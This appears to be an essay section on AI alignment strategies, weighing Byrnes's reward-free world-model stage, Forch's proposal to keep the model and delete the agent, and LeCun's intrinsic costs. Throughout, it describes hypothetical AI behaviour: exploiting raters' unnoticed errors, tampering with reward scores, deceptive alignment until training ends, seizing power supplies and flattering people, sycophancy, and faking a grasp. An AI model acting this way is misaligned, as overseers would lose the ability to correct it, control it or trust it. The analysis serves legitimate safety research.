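Byrnes thinks people need reinforcement learning both to gain a skill and to use it. In an online discussion in 2026, he gave the example of a mathematician who tries a proof strategy that fails and is then less likely to try it on similar problems. The same applies to a pianist learning a new song or a lawyer with a case unlike any she has seen. Byrnes concluded that a cortex-like algorithm with no reinforcement learning attached couldn't do anything useful beyond the trivial.

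If Byrnes is right, an AI that has only made predictions will be bad at most things, including escaping. The reward-free stage would be safer because the AI would lack both the motive and the skill to resist. But this lack of skill also limits what the AI can understand by the end of the stage. It can probably learn from films and conversation that flourishing involves health, friends and interesting work. Deciding whether a great achievement is worth ten miserable years is different because it requires returning repeatedly to an uncomfortable question. In Byrnes's account of the brain, valence sustains that kind of thinking.

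The developers therefore have to choose between giving value to a shallow concept early and waiting until the AI has practised thinking for reward, when it may already have goals. An advantage of editing early is that an AI that values flourishing has a motive to understand it better. But the developers would then depend on the AI to deepen the concept in a way they like.

Byrnes expects such an AI to need curiosity, which would help it learn without giving it a task. But a curiosity reward could also make the AI willing to resist its developers before they have supplied any values. In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that a curious AI may expect people to run out of interesting things to show it, which would give it a reason to gain control over its own situation.

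They could reduce this risk by letting curiosity choose only which recording the AI watches next. The AI would then have no influence over what happens in a recording, but it would miss whatever an agent learns only from its own movements. An interval of this kind seems plausible for simple concepts and a confined system. It is much less certain that the interval would last until the AI has a concept of flourishing worth aiming at.

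### From watching people to acting like them

Language models may make this order of training look safer than it would be for other systems, for a reason Byrnes explains in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). When a language model learns in pretraining that the next letter in a text is "a", it also learns to output "a" in that context, so what it observes directly becomes what it does. A person watching someone else talk predicts sounds and images, but talking requires commands to the person's own mouth, and there is no simple way to translate those predictions into commands.

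Byrnes argues that people imitate each other because they want to. For example, you are more likely to take up skateboarding if somebody you admire does it, and less likely if somebody you despise does. He traces that motivation back to reward. A pretrained language model, by contrast, imitates text without any motivation.

Byrnes uses partly invented numbers to show how much of a language model's ability comes from imitation. Before any training, a model might have a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ of writing a correct proof of some difficult theorem. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. The probability doubles about 164 times in total, and 156 of those doublings, or 95%, come from pretraining. On this view, post-training mostly selects among kinds of behaviour that the model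 has already learned from people. People who are kind in a text usually aren't preparing to betray someone, so a model that imitates the text tends to be kind in the same way.

A world model does not inherit the motives of the people it observes. Byrnes gives the example of watching a man called Ahmed stand in a queue. You learn that queueing is possible, that Ahmed gets an ice cream after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. None of this makes you want to join the queue unless you already like ice cream. Most people would also feel a little sympathy or scorn for Ahmed, but Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which an AI won't have unless somebody builds them in. However many queues an AI without these drives observed, it could still use what it learned to push in.

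Byrnes goes further and expects a brain-like AGI trained on any reward function we now know how to write to exploit people as it would any other complicated mechanism. Nobody has built such an AI, and he may be too confident. But the narrower point seems right that a reward-free stage could give an AI a detailed understanding of kindness without any inclination to be kind. V-JEPA 2 was trained on a great deal of video of people, and it did nothing with a robot arm until an engineer gave it a goal image.

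An exception arises when the recordings include commands that the robot can carry out. If a person has steered the robot's arm, a network that learns to predict the person's next command can send its prediction straight to the motors. Dreamer 4 learned to imitate players in a similar way. Engineers could therefore add human-like behavior by imitation, but the system would then have something like goals before they added any task reward. Reinforcement learning might also erode that behavior, because it selects whatever succeeds. Byrnes expects even language models to become less trustworthy as more of their ability comes from reinforcement learning.

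### Learning to please the overseers

An AI that already has broad concepts should at least generalise better from a reward. Ngo and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English. It also followed them in French, so it seems to have learned something general, like obedience. A simpler agent, trained to open boxes with keys, generalised less well. Boxes outnumbered keys during its training, so collecting keys always helped. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, it went on collecting keys it had no use for.

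A good world model can also make a bad goal more harmful. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a learned world model and scores its plans with a learned reward model. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model can make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. For example, a kitchen robot that values an empty gripper might do little damage while it has a poor idea of how to let go, but with an accurate model it would drop every plate immediately.

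The wrong goal may concern the people who give the rewards. Ngo and colleagues use the term "situational awareness" for an AI's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, such as how developers train it and what its supervisors look for. An early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions on such subjects. The AGI they imagine also learns to predict its observations before it receives any reward. Developers then train a policy and a value function on top of this network, largely with rewards learned from human feedback. Such a system may already know a great deal about how people give rewards when it receives its first one.

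Suppose people rate 1,000 of an AI's answers and misjudge 30 of them, marking false answers as right and true ones as wrong. An AI that aims to tell the truth earns the reward 970 times, while one that aims to say what the raters will believe can earn it all 1,000 times. Ngo and colleagues expect training to favour whichever goal is more consistently rewarded. An AI would have trouble finding the second goal if it had never heard of raters, but years of reading about them would give it the concept in advance.

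Situational awareness would also make the fault hard to correct. The AI could behave well most of the time and exploit raters' mistakes only where it expected nobody to notice. Penalising it when it is caught would then teach it which tricks go unnoticed. It might also come to value the feedback itself, such as the score a supervisor records. This could happen even if the raters made no mistakes, because tampering with the score would increase its reward whatever behaviour the reward was meant to encourage.

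Some of this already happens in a mild form, since language models trained on human feedback tend to agree with a user's stated views. But keeping an AI ignorant of its training wouldn't prevent the problem altogether. In 2017, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grasp a ball. Even with no knowledge of its supervisors, the claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

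Learning goals first is also dangerous, because an AI that has a goal and then works out how its training operates has a reason to behave well until the training ends. If it does, developers will trust it, deploy copies of it and leave its goal alone. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. An AI in a reward-free stage has no goal to protect in this way, which is an advantage, but it would be unusually well informed when it began learning from reward.

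Developers could try to keep both advantages by limiting what the AI predicts. A model trained only on recordings of kitchens will know very little about machine learning, but it also won't know much about human flourishing, and recordings rich enough to teach that would probably include information about AI training too. Editing the AI's values directly, as Byrnes proposed, avoids the conflict between truth and approval only until the AI learns from anyone's ratings.

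### Keeping the model and discarding the agent

In the 2026 discussion with Byrnes, Valentin Forch proposed something more radical. Even if developers have to use reinforcement learning to obtain a good world model, they could delete the agent afterwards, keep only the model, and plan with classical methods such as tree search or model predictive control. The safety problem would then be to make the model intelligible, which Forch considered easier than giving an agent the right goals.

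His main example was driving. A model that predicts the behaviour of a car and its surroundings 50 times a second, and stays reliable for 30 seconds even when somebody tries to fool it, would be extremely useful without a sophisticated learned policy. Staying reliable for that long is a demanding standard, since 30 seconds is 1,500 steps. With ε set to 1 and an effective horizon of that length, the worst-case bound in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* allows a largest error in probability of less than one in two million. A real car replans constantly, so it wouldn't need such a strict guarantee.

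Byrnes asked how anyone would read the model, which he imagined as a network of 10 million unlabelled nodes with a billion connections between them. One connection might link a brand of tyre with a style of hubcap, but nobody would know that from looking at it. A plan would be a list of a few thousand of these nodes, and an inspector would have to work out from that list whether carrying out the plan would kill 200 million people.

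Forch replied that only a few high-level nodes, far fewer than 100, would be active at once, just as a person can imagine only a few things at a time. Researchers could identify these nodes by checking which ones stay the same when the input changes slightly. He also proposed that developers run any policy inside the model before using it, check whether many more people die than during ordinary human activity, and discard the policy if anything looks suspicious.

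Such a test would probably catch an openly destructive policy. It would be worse at catching one that benefits from the model's mistakes, because the test relies on the same model, and Tian and colleagues' models couldn't detect their own failed plans. Running the test on a second model, trained on different data, would work better.

Byrnes's other objection was that the model would keep changing. He estimated that a person consults their world model about five times a second and changes it about as often. At that rate, an inspector who spent a minute on each query and each change would need ten minutes to check one second of the AI's thinking. Forch thought developers could test a policy once and then run it at full speed. That works if the model has stopped learning. If it is still learning, the test result goes out of date for the same reason a reward predictor does.

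Byrnes also argued that competitors wouldn't wait. While one firm paused its AI for inspection, another would be running 100,000 copies at full speed. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he assumes other groups would catch up with the first brain-like AGI within a year or two, and quite possibly within months. Forch would rather persuade governments to ban superintelligence and settle for machines of roughly human ability. Byrnes thinks anyone who can build such a machine is at most a year or two from superintelligence, because they could run a million copies that think faster than people and share what they learn.

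Competition counts against any safety measure that takes time, not just Forch's. Much of the disagreement is about which machines matter. V-JEPA 2 is already close to what Forch describes, with a frozen model, a simple search and no learned policy. There is little reason to think a larger version for driving or warehouse work would need an agent. Byrnes is worried about AIs that found companies and do research on their own. These have to learn continually from what they try, so deleting the agent would remove most of what makes them useful.

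Inspecting the model before attaching reward still seems worthwhile. A model trained only to predict has no motive to hide anything, so developers can find and label its concepts under better conditions than they will have later. They would need to repeat the work as the model changed, but they would start with labels they could trust.

### Control through built-in costs

LeCun expects control to come from the agent's fixed intrinsic cost instead of from the order of training. He has presented the design as a path to "controllable and steerable" AI. In his critique, Byrnes accepts that the design might lead to such AI, but only if someone solves the hard problem of how to specify the intrinsic cost.

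Some of the costs LeCun suggests would make a robot harder to control. A robot that dislikes a low battery, and realises that people might not recharge it, has a reason to seize control of its own power supply. It might start by flattering them. A robot that dislikes pain has a similar reason to make sure nobody can hurt it. Leaving out these costs wouldn't be enough, because many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentive. Treating the robot well wouldn't be enough either. Byrnes points out that a sociopath also feels hunger and pain, but doesn't become kind because others are kind.

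LeCun's social costs are supposed to counteract this. Byrnes used the example of a film-making machine to show how a network that scores human happiness could fail. He thinks the critic, which predicts future costs, could fail too, because it may misjudge plans unlike anything the AI has done before. An AI that can invent new technology has many such plans to choose from, and its search will favour the ones whose costs the critic underestimates.

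A reward-free stage could help developers correct the scoring network before there is an agent. Once they have a world model, they could search its simulated scenes for the ones that score highest, show those to people, correct the scores, retrain the network and search again. This would probably find the films with strange textures, and perhaps also the people strapped to beds. But the search covers only what the model can simulate at that point, and LeCun's requirement that the cost function never change would rule out further corrections after the agent had learned to simulate more.

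A reply to Byrnes argued that a modified version of LeCun's design could be aligned. It proposed an "Altruism Controller" that records how much social and selfish costs usually contribute to each kind of decision. For example, saving power might normally dominate when the robot opens a cupboard, and people's happiness when it plans its day. If saving power suddenly dominated a plan for the day, the controller would make the robot reconsider. The reply also proposed extra critics trained to judge whether a plan's ethics, science and reasoning are sound.

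The controller might catch a robot that neglects people for the sake of its battery, but it would miss the failure Byrnes describes, in which the social score is wrong. For example, a plan to strap people to beds and drug them would look unusually altruistic, because nearly all of its appeal comes from the happiness score. The reply concedes that the controller could fail, that the robot could tamper with it, and that the approach needs an enormous amount of new science.

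People also disagree about ethics, and according to the reply this is perhaps the biggest obstacle to training the extra critics. Byrnes answered that he wouldn't know what code to write even if only one person's opinion counted. His answer seems fair, because the proposal specifies what the critics should detect but includes no method for training them to do so.

### What Byrnes now thinks of his plan

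Byrnes has become more doubtful about the plan in which a reward-free stage had its clearest purpose. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he writes that the plan has severe problems that may have no solution. He dislikes how it clashes with continual learning, because developers give the AI good desires at one moment and then have to hope its desires stay good as it learns new things and gains new options. It also bothers him that the AI's motives would be unlike those of any agent so far. By *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he was "much more pessimistic" about this approach than about his main alternative.

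The alternative is to give the AI a reward function modelled on human social instincts. One part would reward it when it thinks someone it regards as a friend is happy. Another would reward it when such a person thinks well of it. Byrnes believes this second kind of reward is how people come to take pride in being honest or helpful. He has severe doubts about this plan too, partly because human instincts may produce decent behaviour only among people of roughly equal power.

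Learning by watching still has a place in Byrnes's approach, because the reward function has to recognise human feelings. Byrnes leans towards letting the AI watch a lot of video, after which programmers would find its concepts of emotions, label them and connect them to the reward function. The AI would then work out its own values from the rewards. Byrnes also thinks developers who had to choose should mostly keep updating the AI's reactions from new labels instead of freezing them, even though the AI may eventually learn to exploit the labels.

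Another part of the new plan seems to need reward early on. Byrnes wants an AI that is scrupulously honest, and he suspects that such honesty in people like himself grows out of an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. Someone with that drive comes to admire others who explain things clearly, and then takes pride in doing the same. An AI that develops this way would presumably have to enjoy understanding things while it learns about the world, which a strictly reward-free stage would rule out.
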